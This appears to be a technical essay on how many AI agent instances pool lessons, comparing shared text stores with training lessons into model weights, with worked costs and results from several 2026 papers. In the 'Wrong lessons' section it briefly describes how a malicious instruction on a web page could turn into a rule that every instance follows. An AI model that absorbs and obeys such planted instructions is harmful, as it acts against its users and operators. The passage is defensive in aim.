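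Lessons that many copies learn survive averaging much better. In Hinton's main example, the copies read different parts of the internet, where the same grammar and programming idioms turn up everywhere. Their weight updates therefore point in similar directions, and averaging them cancels out the quirks of what each copy read.

Having many instances also helps when the evidence is noisy. Suppose one method of diagnosing an intermittent test failure works 52% of the time and another works 50% of the time. An instance that tries each method 100 times can't tell which is better, because chance typically moves each success rate by about 5 percentage points. With a million attempts per method, chance moves it by only about 0.05 points. A collective could find this difference within days, without any single instance having to notice it or write it down.

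The learning signal may carry very little information, however. Letta points out that reinforcement learning often reduces a whole attempt to one number. If an attempt either passes or fails, and passes with probability p, the result conveys on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when half of the attempts pass, 0.47 bits when 90% pass and 0.08 bits when 99% pass. At a 90% pass rate, the results of a million tasks contain at most 59 kilobytes of information, which training then spreads across 140 gigabytes of weights. The better the agents become, the less each result tells them.

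An error message contains much more information than a reward. When a payment fails, a reward of zero shows only that something went wrong, while the error message may give the date format that the service required. Letta counts this as an advantage of learning through text, since an agent can turn such feedback directly into a note.

But the limit comes from the reward, not the weights. Supervised fine-tuning learns from every token, and a token the model gave a probability of 0.1 supplies 3.3 bits. A company can also make up for a weak signal with volume. Cursor does this with its Tab model, which gets at most about one bit from each accepted or rejected suggestion.

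### Copies that are not identical

Hinton's argument also requires every copy to be exactly the same model. Many collectives wouldn't meet this condition. A company might use a large model for difficult code and a small one for routine fixes, and these would have different numbers of weights. Even two models of the same size don't average well unless they started from the same weights, as McMahan and colleagues found with their digit-recognition networks.

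Different models can still learn from one another if one trains on the other's outputs. Hinton says an older analog computer would have to teach a younger one this way, because its knowledge is tied to its own hardware, and he calls the process slow and painful. Two different digital models can do it faster, but they can't copy each other's weights, and one of them has to produce outputs worth learning from.

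Text works with any model that can read it, which is a large part of Letta's case for stores. Ten thousand instances can each save a note at the same moment, without waiting for a training run, and an instance running a different model can read those notes a second later. The notes also remain when a new model replaces the old one. Letta argues that storing lessons in the weights ties their owner to a single model, and that upgrading means losing everything the old model learned.

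That last claim is too strong for a company that keeps its logs. The company can train the next model on them, so the experience isn't lost, but it has to pay to repeat the training for every new model and test each time whether the model has learned the lessons. The loss is more serious for customers who rent a model, since they usually can't train its weights at all.

Notes can also lose value when used with a different model, as GEPA's instructions did. A company with a million stored notes would need a way to check which ones still help after each model upgrade.

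Letta also argues that companies can easily undo changes to text, while models are too large for anyone to save a copy after each piece of new knowledge. That is true if every lesson or user needs a separate copy, but it is less of a problem when all instances share one model. A company that updated its 70-billion-parameter model every five hours would produce about 245 terabytes of old versions in a year, which would just fit on the 245.76-terabyte solid-state drive that Yamanaka and colleagues mention.

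### Eighty gigabytes of logs a day

The collective in the running example completes a million tasks a day. Each task produces 20,000 tokens, so the daily total is 20 billion tokens, or about 80 gigabytes of text.

Storing these logs is much easier than using them. The same drive would hold more than eight years of logs, but if each instance can read 2,000 tokens of lessons before a task, it sees only one ten-millionth of what the collective wrote in a day. A context of a million tokens would hold one twenty-thousandth of that day's output and take much more compute to process.

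Training can take in more. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so one pass over a day's logs would take the 70-billion-parameter model 8.4 × 10²¹ operations. About 243 chips could do this in a day if each sustained 400 trillion operations a second. But a model retains little from a single pass, and 100 passes over each day's logs would take 24,300 chips. Memorising the logs would also fill an empty model's capacity in under two days, even if they compressed to an eighth of their size.

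Neither channel can carry everything, so the company has to choose what to share. A small, cheap model could do the first round of selection. If it cost $0.10 per million tokens, like the cheapest model in the earlier price comparison, reading all 20 billion tokens would cost $2,000 a day. But reading one log at a time doesn't show whether its lesson is new or whether 5,000 other instances learned it that morning. Checking this requires comparing lessons across logs, and that work grows with the number of instances.

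### What grows with the number of instances

The table shows what happens if the collective grows tenfold and each instance keeps doing 100 tasks a day. It assumes that an instance adds one entry and reads 2,000 tokens of lessons for every task, and that each server runs ten instances.

| Daily amount, unless stated | 10,000 instances | 100,000 instances |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | 80 gigabytes | 800 gigabytes |
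| New entries in the store | 1 million | 10 million |
| Lesson tokens that instances read | 2 billion | 20 billion |
| Pairs of new entries that could repeat or contradict each other | 500 billion | 50 trillion |
| Chips for one training pass over all the logs | 243 | 2,430 |
| Traffic to deploy one new version of the model | 140 terabytes | 1,400 terabytes |
| Size of the weights each instance uses | 140 gigabytes | 140 gigabytes |

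Most of these amounts grow in proportion to the number of instances. Deployment scales especially well because servers that have the new weights can copy them to others, doubling the number of updated servers each round. Reaching 1,000 servers takes 10 rounds, and reaching 10,000 takes 14.

The upkeep of the store is the exception. Ten times as many entries make about a hundred times as many pairs to check for contradictions. No company would check every pair, since a note about payments can't contradict one about log files, but entries on the same subject still accumulate. As the store grows, more wrong entries also rank above the right one in searches. And as instances multiply, those that edit the same page overwrite one another more often.

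Conflicting notes are especially damaging in a shared store because an instance may base its whole decision on one of them. Yamanaka and colleagues compare this to training with a learning rate close to 1, at which a single experience completely replaces what the learner believed before. Suppose one instance writes that clearing a cache fixes an intermittent test failure, and another writes that it doesn't. Both may have accurately reported what they saw. Training blends thousands of such cases because it takes small steps, but with a store, someone has to count them.

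More instances also bring each lesson to light sooner, which helps the two channels in different ways. If one instance comes across a lesson λ times a day on average, N instances come across it λN times. A store needs a single good entry, so the average wait is

1/(λN)

days. Training that needs k examples has to wait about k times as long. In the earlier example, the new date format turned up three times in five hours, and an adapter needed about a dozen examples. The store would have its entry after an hour and 40 minutes, and training would have its examples after 20 hours. With ten times as many instances, these waits fall to 10 minutes and two hours. Growth cuts both by the same factor, but it saves training 18 hours and the store only an hour and a half.

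Once the store has a correct entry, further discoveries of the same fact mostly add duplicates, though they can confirm that it is still true. Training keeps benefiting from repetition for much longer. Neither the confirmation nor the extra training benefit applies to a lesson about one customer's project, because other customers' instances will never come across it.

### Ten agents and one notebook

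Very few experiments have varied the number of contributors, and those that did tested shared memory without also training weights on the same contributions. They can show how shared memory scales, but not whether weight updates would scale better. The evidence that weight updates work at a large scale comes mainly from products such as Cursor's, which had no matching shared memory for comparison.

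Yamanaka and colleagues changed ExpeL, the agent that learns rules from its successes and failures, so that ten agents could share their successful logs and rules. Each agent answered 50 questions from HotpotQA in its own random order. The agents took turns, and the researchers recorded the success rate of the last agent in each round, which could draw on everything the others had done. For comparison, a single agent answered all 500 questions in the same interleaved order.

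The agents that shared memory reached a success rate of 0.62 after 50 questions each. The single agent needed all 500 to reach the same rate. Both figures are averages over eight runs.

Both cases used 500 attempts in total. Sharing divided the work among ten agents but didn't increase how much they learned from each attempt. Sharing is still valuable because ten agents working in parallel can collect that many attempts in about a tenth of the time one agent would need.

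The design also makes a tie likely because, in each round, the last agent to answer had access to almost exactly as much experience as the single agent had at the same point. The test could have revealed damage from combining ten agents' rules, but it found none. The ten agents also appear to have worked through the same 50 questions in different orders, so an agent late in the experiment could often consult a log of another agent answering the same question. Ten thousand coding agents would more often meet tasks that no agent had attempted.

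### When other people's experience stops helping

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested sharing among agents that serve different people. In its system, ShareMem, each user's agent keeps its own notes on how to do tasks and adds the general parts to a shared pool, while personal preferences stay with the user. For example, a shared note about writing code might include a step for checking the user's naming convention, which the agent then looks up in that user's own memory.

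On Mind2Web, a set of recorded tasks on real websites, the researchers spread experience among 20 simulated users so that, at first, no user had notes about the websites they would be tested on. Access to the pool raised the share of correct steps by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the model.

They then changed which user had which experience and repeated the test with the model Qwen 3.6-27B.

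| Test tasks for which the user already had notes on the same website | Gain from the shared pool |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.10 points |
| 50% | 1.30 points |
| 99% | −0.13 points |

Sharing helped only while there were gaps to fill. A larger collective is therefore most useful to instances that are new to a project or often get unfamiliar tasks. An agent that has worked on the same code for months may gain almost nothing when another instance joins a collective of thousands.

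Larger pools did no better than smaller ones. In three tests on multi-session coding, Hu and colleagues compared a pool that only grew with one that a model kept revising by merging and deleting entries. The growing pools ended with 462 to 493 entries and scored 62.7 to 68.6 out of 100. The revised pools ended with 40, 17 and 1 entries and scored 69.3, 66.9 and 71.7 respectively.

The size of the pool can't be the only reason. The model that wrote entries for the growing pool didn't see what the pool already contained, and the researchers rebuilt the users' own notes for each comparison. A pool of one entry probably contributed little to that top score, which must have come mostly from the user's own notes and preferences. Still, more than 400 extra entries brought no visible benefit.

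Bad contributions can also reach more agents in a shared pool. When Hu and colleagues replaced human demonstrations on Mind2Web with the agents' own attempts, agents with the pool lost 5.9 points, while agents with only their own notes lost 1.5. The agents without the pool had no notes about the test websites in either case, so they had less benefit to lose.

Pooling users' preferences showed most clearly how a group's data can crowd out an individual's. In one version, the system gave each agent the ten pooled preferences that best matched its task, and on average fewer than two belonged to the agent's own user. Reserving seven places for that user improved performance, but some agents still applied other people's preferences, even though the system had labelled the source and told them not to. These groups had 20 or 56 users. With ten thousand, a search that ignored ownership would hardly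 ever return the right person's preference.

### Merging a hundred lessons at once

A playbook avoids this crowding because a model condenses everyone's lessons into one text. *Combee* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how many lessons a model can condense at once. It started with ACE, which normally edits its playbook after every attempt. This takes a long time with thousands of logs to process. The obvious way to speed it up is to review many attempts in parallel and give all the lessons to one model, which then makes a single edit.

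On Formula, a test of calculations with financial data, the playbook had 264 items when the model processed one attempt at a time, and the agent got 87.0% of the answers right. When the model merged the lessons of 100 attempts, the playbook had 21 items and accuracy fell to 72.5%. On FiNER, a test of labelling terms in financial documents, large batches cut the playbook from 246 items to 11 and accuracy from 76.0% to 70.6%.

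All the lessons fit in the model's context, but it kept broad advice and dropped details, such as how to round the result of a particular formula. On Formula, processing attempts one at a time had produced 19 items that agents marked as helpful at least three times, while merging 100 at once produced none.

This resembles what happens to a rare lesson when a server averages the weights of many copies. Both methods compress many experiences into one result of limited size, and what most of those experiences share survives best. A searchable store can keep the rare lesson intact, but an instance then has to find it.

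Combee, the method that Li and colleagues propose, merges in stages. It divides n lessons into about √n groups, has a model merge each group, and then merges the results. With 100 lessons, that makes ten groups of ten, so the model never merges more than about ten inputs at once. Combee also makes two copies of each lesson and shuffles them into different groups, so a lesson that is lost in one group may still be kept in another. On Formula, the extra copy raised accuracy from 82.5% to 85.5%.

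On AppWorld, the benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, the results with DeepSeek-V3.1 were:

| Method | Attempts merged at once | Time to build the playbook | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No playbook | – | – | 53.3 |
| ACE | 1 | 86 minutes | 58.1 |
| ACE | 10 | 19 minutes | 65.4 |
| ACE | 40 | 5 minutes | 55.7 |
| Combee | 40 | 7 minutes | 65.8 |

Merging ten attempts at once worked better than learning from them one at a time, perhaps because a model that sees several attempts together can tell which lessons recur. With 40 attempts, ordinary merging lost most of this benefit, while Combee kept it. Combee's advantage over the best ordinary setting was mainly speed.

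Li and colleagues report their largest speed-up, about seventeenfold, on tasks that an agent performs by typing commands. The agent solved 32.2% of the test tasks without a playbook, 37.9% with one built from single attempts and 35.6% with Combee's. It attempted each of the 29 test tasks three times, so these figures correspond to 28, 33 and 31 successes out of 87, and differences that small could be chance.

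Combee merged between 30 and 94 attempts at a time. A million attempts a day would make a thousand groups of a thousand, each ten times as large as the group that ruined the Formula playbook. Keeping the groups to ten would take six stages and about 111,000 merges a day. Ten times as many attempts would need only one more stage, but every stage can lose useful details. If each stage preserved 95% of them, six would preserve about 74%. Nobody has tested whether real losses build up like this. Even without losses, a single playbook would be too short to hold what a million varied tasks can teach.

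### What each side expects

The start-up Engram favors weight updates. It trains a separate model for each team on the team's documents and its conversations with AI agents, mostly using adapters. In *Memory and Continual Learning*, an episode of Sequoia Capital's podcast, founders Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin argue that such a model should know a company the way an employee of several years does.

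Their main objection to stores is that an agent has to know what to look for. An employee who hears about a colleague's project may remember related work that nobody asked about. Lin thinks a model can make such connections only if the knowledge is in its weights, because a search begins with a question. This is plausible, but the reversal curse shows that training on a fact doesn't guarantee the model can recall it from every direction.

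The founders also expect large token savings as agents produce more text. Biderman says that a trained model could use a hundredth as many tokens, because it wouldn't have to search for and reread the same files. In one comparison he describes a thousandfold reduction, from 100,000 tokens to 100. He gives no measurements for either figure, and both founders have a business to promote.

Weights can store knowledge compactly, as another of his comparisons shows. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model take up about 100 gigabytes and hold an imprecise memory of much of the internet, while its KV cache for a single long text can be almost as large. But the imprecision of the weights is a problem when an agent needs an exact date format.

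Engram's plan is hard to reconcile with Hinton's argument. Hinton's copies learn from one another because they are identical, whereas Lin imagines everyone having a different model. She has good reasons, since much of what teams know is private, and one team's way of working may contradict another's, so a single set of weights can't satisfy both. ShareMem's agents had trouble with other people's preferences, which supports her view.

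But when the weights are divided among teams, each adapter has less experience to learn from. Suppose the ten thousand instances belong to 500 teams of 20, each with its own adapter. If a lesson turns up in one task out of a thousand, the whole collective would see a dozen examples in 17 minutes, while a single team would need six days. The company would also have to test 500 adapters and retrain them all whenever it changed the underlying model.

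Letta, which sells agents that keep their memories as text, predicts that those memories will become more valuable than any model's weights. It also expects agents to eventually train some of the memories into weights, because long contexts are expensive. Engram assumes that its models will always use tools and some outside notes. Letta and Engram therefore both expect a mixture, but they differ over which part will last. Letta expects a company to carry its text from one model to the next, while Engram expects the trained model to become the main way for people and agents to reach what a company knows.

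Neither company has shown how to divide lessons between shared weights and external memory as the number of instances grows. Biderman would write down last year's hotel room number and memorise the password to his home, but when his interviewer asked what belongs in the weights and what belongs outside them, he called it "an unsolved problem".

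## Moving lessons from the store into the weights

A common answer to the question Biderman left open is to use both channels at different speeds. An instance writes a lesson to the shared store at once, so others can use it within minutes. Later, the company trains the lessons that have lasted into the weights and stops loading them as text.

### Why fast and slow learning seemed to need separate systems

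The idea comes from a 1995 theory by James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly that people have two complementary learning systems. The hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, quickly records particular experiences. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, slowly learns what many experiences have in common.

A single system would struggle to do both jobs. As *Episodic looking* (2026) explains, adapting quickly to change requires a bias towards recent experience, which conflicts with learning what holds in general. In the earlier example of a model with two weights, a small step on the new data alone lowers the new loss by about 10η and raises the old one by 5η. If half the training examples are old ones, the new gradient, (3, 1), and the old gradient, (−2, 1), average to (0.5, 1), so a step lowers the new loss by 2.5η and leaves the old loss unchanged. The new lesson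 then takes about four times as many steps to learn, and something else has to hold it in the meantime.

In the theory, the hippocampus holds recent experiences and replays them to the neocortex during rest and sleep. The neocortex gradually fits them in with existing knowledge. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (2026) describes the trade-off between the fast system, which keeps exact details but doesn't connect them, and the slow one, which connects them but loses detail.

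### Where the comparison with the brain fails

In an AI system, the shared store loosely corresponds to the hippocampus and the weights to the neocortex. *EVAF* (2026), which trains selected experience into an adapter, borrows the two-store design but states that it is not a model of the mind.

One difference is that a text store needn't fade or fill up, and the model can read it directly, so a company could leave a lesson there permanently. Rajesh and colleagues do this in PANINI, which they compare to human memory. PANINI consolidates experience entirely within the store by turning documents into a network of linked questions and answers, and it never trains the model. On six question-answering benchmarks, it scored 5% to 7% higher on average than competing systems and put 2 to 30 times fewer tokens into the context. Some of the savings people expect from training lessons into the weights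 are therefore available without any training.

PANINI's questions and answers could also serve as training examples. They include reversed versions, such as asking who was born on a given date, which would help with the reversal curse. But Rajesh and colleagues use them only for retrieval, so PANINI isn't a method for choosing what to train into the weights.

Brains and neural networks also differ in how they correct memories. When a person recalls an established memory, it becomes changeable again for a while, and the brain has to restabilise it. Neuroscientists call this reconsolidation, and *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* points out that neural networks have no equivalent. An instance can apply an outdated lesson a thousand times, and fail every time, without changing the weights.

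### Choosing what to train in

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends moving only patterns that agents have verified repeatedly into the weights. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) sorts lessons by how general they are. It keeps records of single episodes in the store, puts lasting rules that hold in any context into the weights, and allows skills in either. Following these recommendations, a company with a large store would choose which entries to move based on how often instances use them, whether they are true and how long they will stay true.

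The procedure for diagnosing intermittent test failures does well on all three. In the earlier cost example, 200,000 tasks a day used it, and keeping it in context cost $4,000 a day. The results of those tasks show whether it works, and little in it depends on any one company's software.

The date format is harder to rule out than it looks because it quickly passes a test of truth. TEPA's formula for an entry's validity gives a score of 0.99 after 98 successes and no failures. If 1,000 tasks a day use the date format, it reaches that score in less than two and a half hours.

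Those successes all come from the same morning, so they show that the format is right today but give almost no evidence that it will still be right next month. If formats last seven days on average, this one will almost certainly be out of date by then. The company can see how often the format changes from the store's history, where the payment service's entry has changed several times. A sensible rule would therefore count the weeks an entry has lasted as well as the times it has worked.

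Many short-lived entries can still contain a lasting lesson. If the store has recorded hundreds of format changes at different services, the company could train its model to look up the current format before it sends a payment. The habit stays useful when the format changes, and the format itself never enters the weights.

### Training, testing and retiring an entry

Once the company has chosen the debugging procedure, it needs tasks for the model to practise on. It can take a few hundred intermittent test failures from the logs. It should also include tests that fail every time, or the model may learn to rerun every failed test, even those that will fail again.

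*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* cites evidence that general principles survive repeated updates better than accounts of particular cases. So an entry that explains why to run a failing test alone is probably better training material than a transcript of one instance doing so.

The transfer itself can use context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a text as it does with the text in its context. This is the self-distillation method described earlier, with the store entry e in place of the demonstration:

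L(θ) = D_KL(π_θ(· | x) ‖ π_old(· | x, e))

Here π_old is the current model and π_θ is the model in training. Suppose the next step is either to run the failing test alone or to start editing code. With the entry, the model runs the test alone 90% of the time, and without it only 20%. The loss is then

0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) = 1.36

If training raises the 20% to 80%, the loss falls to 0.04. The formula doesn't measure whether the procedure is any good. Distillation copies whatever the entry makes the model do, so the procedure has to be checked before training.

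Next, the company tests the new model without the entry. It can use live traffic, because so many tasks need the procedure. Suppose the new model gets 10,000 of these tasks with the entry and 10,000 without it, and succeeds at about 80% in each group. Chance typically moves the difference by about 0.6 percentage points, so a real drop of two points would stand out. Those 20,000 tasks arrive in under two and a half hours. The company also has to run its usual tests for damage to other abilities.

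If the new model passes, the company removes the procedure from the playbook. If it fails, the procedure stays there, and the company loses only what it spent on training.

Moving lessons into the weights too often or too rarely may do harm. TMEM, which trains an agent's recent experience into an adapter, waits until a set amount of text has built up before each update. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* reports that TMEM did best on one memory benchmark when it waited for 4,000 tokens and on another when it waited for 12,000. Shorter and longer waits both gave worse results, probably because frequent updates are fragmentary and rare ones have to compress too much at once.

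### Two plans for a complete system

Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a design that came out of a research seminar on continual learning. Their agent normally works on tasks, retrieving memories and writing new ones. Occasionally, after gathering enough experience, it stops taking in new information while it replays its stored memories, trains what is useful into its main model, and compresses or deletes entries.

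They want this training to improve the model's general abilities rather than make it memorise entries. That aim suits the debugging procedure much better than the date format. They leave open what should start the process, and mention a full store, a fixed schedule or a particular event as possibilities.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes a loop of selection, consolidation and revision. An agent selects experience by novelty, usefulness and frequency, then consolidates it by training verified lessons into adapters. When the weights give wrong results on new evidence, the agent revises the outdated knowledge by writing it out as text, inspecting it and correcting it.

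Suppose the trained procedure includes fixing the random seed, and a new testing tool ignores seeds. An instance would notice the failures, write out the steps it had been following and put a corrected version in the store. Other instances would get the correction within minutes, but Wu and colleagues' phone-app tests suggest it might not fully work until the next training run.

Neither plan comes with an experiment on the full loop, though other researchers have tested parts of it.

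### What experiments have shown so far

*Dual-Layer Agentic Memory with Fast Write Routing and Slow Consolidation* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a working version. When a fact arrives, a small network predicts whether the model already knows it, and the system stores it only if the model is predicted not to. Later, the system fine-tunes the model on the stored facts, written both as statements and as questions with answers. This training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning rather than context distillation. The system deletes a fact from the store only if the fine-tuned model can answer questions about it without help.

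The researchers tested an 8-billion-parameter model on streams of simple facts mixed with questions:

| Set-up | Share of facts stored | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no store | 0% | 38.0% |
| Original model, selective store | 64.8% | 84.0% |
| Original model, everything stored | 100% | 87.8% |
| Fine-tuned model, no store | 0% | 69.2% |
| Fine-tuned model, selective store | 32.1% | 89.8% |
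| Fine-tuned model, everything stored | 100% | 92.3% |

After fine-tuning, the system stored half as many facts and answered more questions correctly. But the model still did much better with a store than without one.

Li and colleagues also tested 30,203 facts, using 30 differently worded questions for each. Of the 23,104 facts that had needed the store, the fine-tuned model could now answer 10,683 (46%) without it. Of the 7,099 that the original model could answer without the store, 1,752 (25%) now needed it. The standard was strict, since one failed wording was enough to count a fact as lost. The fine-tuned model also stopped declining to answer, so when it lacked a fact, it gave a wrong answer.

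Li and colleagues argue that the store can correct such damage. But it can correct only facts it contains, and the system doesn't store facts the model already knows. If training then makes the model lose one of those facts, the store has no entry for it until the fact happens to arrive again.

The meaning of the 46% is also somewhat unclear. Li and colleagues describe the 30,203 facts as held out. If the fine-tuning included them, the figure shows that the model learned them. If it didn't, the model can't have memorised them, and much of the gain may come from learning the form of answer the test required.

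On October 27, 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* introduced a "sleep" phase that moves lessons between parts of one model. The method and results are in *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), a version of which has been public since September 2025. Behrouz and colleagues compare today's language models to people with a form of amnesia who remember the distant past and the present moment but can't form new lasting memories.

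Their model has blocks of weights that change at different rates. Before an update overwrites what a fast-changing block has learned, the model goes through a sleep phase. The system adds a small set of new weights to the next slower block and trains only those, until the model with the updated fast block behaves like the model before the update. The older weights in the slower block stay frozen, which protects what they hold, but the number of weights in use grows.

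In a further stage, the model writes its own training examples and learns to write ones that improve its test results. Behrouz and colleagues call this dreaming, a name Anthropic also uses for an unrelated process that revises notes. They tested the whole method by having a model study passages and then answer questions without access to them. SEAL, an earlier method listed in the table, also trains a model to write its own examples.

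| Method | Correct after one passage | Correct after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning without dreaming | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Full sleep method | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the self-written examples, which suggests that a company moving entries into weights should put much of its effort into generating them. The full method still left more than half of the questions unanswered or wrong, so deleting the passages would not have been safe.

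Sleep did better at preserving skills. When a model studied two unfamiliar languages in turn from material in its context, without sleep it ended up translating almost as poorly as before it had studied. With three stages of consolidation, it translated nearly as well as when it had studied each language alone. In mathematics, sleep raised Qwen3-8B's score on one competition test from 73.8 to 79.2, but on the following year's test only from 68.1 to 69.0.

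These results support slow consolidation as a way to learn without much forgetting. They don't test how to choose entries from a shared store, because Behrouz and colleagues used only one learner and no such store. Li and colleagues used a store, but their facts came from a fixed dataset and were all true. None of these experiments included thousands of instances writing lessons of mixed quality, when selection and verification would matter most.

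### Wrong lessons

Errors are harder to remove from the weights than from the store. Even with careful checking before training, an update can easily contain an error because it carries many lessons. If an update includes 100 lessons and 1% of those that pass the checks are wrong, 63% of updates will contain at least one error. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% lowers this to about 10%.

Deliberate attacks increase the risk. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* warns that when agents condense logs into general rules, they often drop dates and links to sources. One malicious instruction on a web page can then become a rule that every instance relies on.

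The best protection is a record that links each training example to its entry and each entry to its logs. If the debugging procedure turns out to be harmful, the company can go back to the previous model and retrain it without that procedure's examples. It keeps the other 99 lessons but pays for a second update, which costs $20,000 under the earlier assumption.

Separate modules could make removal easier. In *Dynamic Mixture of Latent Memories for Self-Evolving Agents*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics, science and code in turn, adding a new group of adapters for each subject. They kept the original weights and the earlier groups frozen. The system picks the group whose training material most resembles the prompt, or uses the original model if none is close enough. After all three subjects, average accuracy was 10.4% above the original model's. No competing method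 consistently beat the original model when the order of subjects changed.

A company could switch off one of these groups without changing the others. But each group covers a whole subject, so switching one off to remove a single bad lesson would also remove everything else the model had learned about that subject.

### Private lessons

An entry about intermittent failures might mention a customer's server names or an unreleased product, and training a shared model on that entry could reveal these details to everyone who uses the model.

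The transfer makes this more likely because it repeats each lesson many times in different forms. Judging by Tan and colleagues' tests with planted secrets, a few hundred practice tasks built from one carelessly written entry could be enough for the model to memorise a server's name.

A company could train into the weights only the lessons that instances working for several customers have found independently, and rewrite them without names first. It would lose little, since lessons that only one customer needs are usually better kept as notes. But if the company counts uses instead of customers, a very large customer's private habits could look like general practice.

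The rule has to work before training, because deleting an entry afterwards doesn't remove its effects from the weights. If a customer asks for its data to be removed after an update, the company may have to retrain the model to be sure the data is gone.

### Retired lessons that instances still need

*Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* describes CLAM, a system that converts a record of past sessions into an adapter in a single pass through another network, without a training run. This could make moving lessons into the weights much faster. But weights are poor at keeping exact details, and an adapter of limited size can't reproduce everything word for word, so CLAM also keeps the original text. The paper reports that the adapter and the stored text worked best together.

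The debugging procedure might include an exact command that the trained model reproduces only roughly. The company might switch to a new model that never had the training, or a later update might damage the skill. If each monthly update broke 2% of the trained lessons that still worked, about 78% would remain after a year.

The company should therefore keep the text of a retired entry and only stop instances from loading it by default. A million entries of 2,000 tokens each take up only about 8 gigabytes. The company can then repeat each entry's retirement test after every update, and put the debugging procedure back in the playbook if the new model needs it again.
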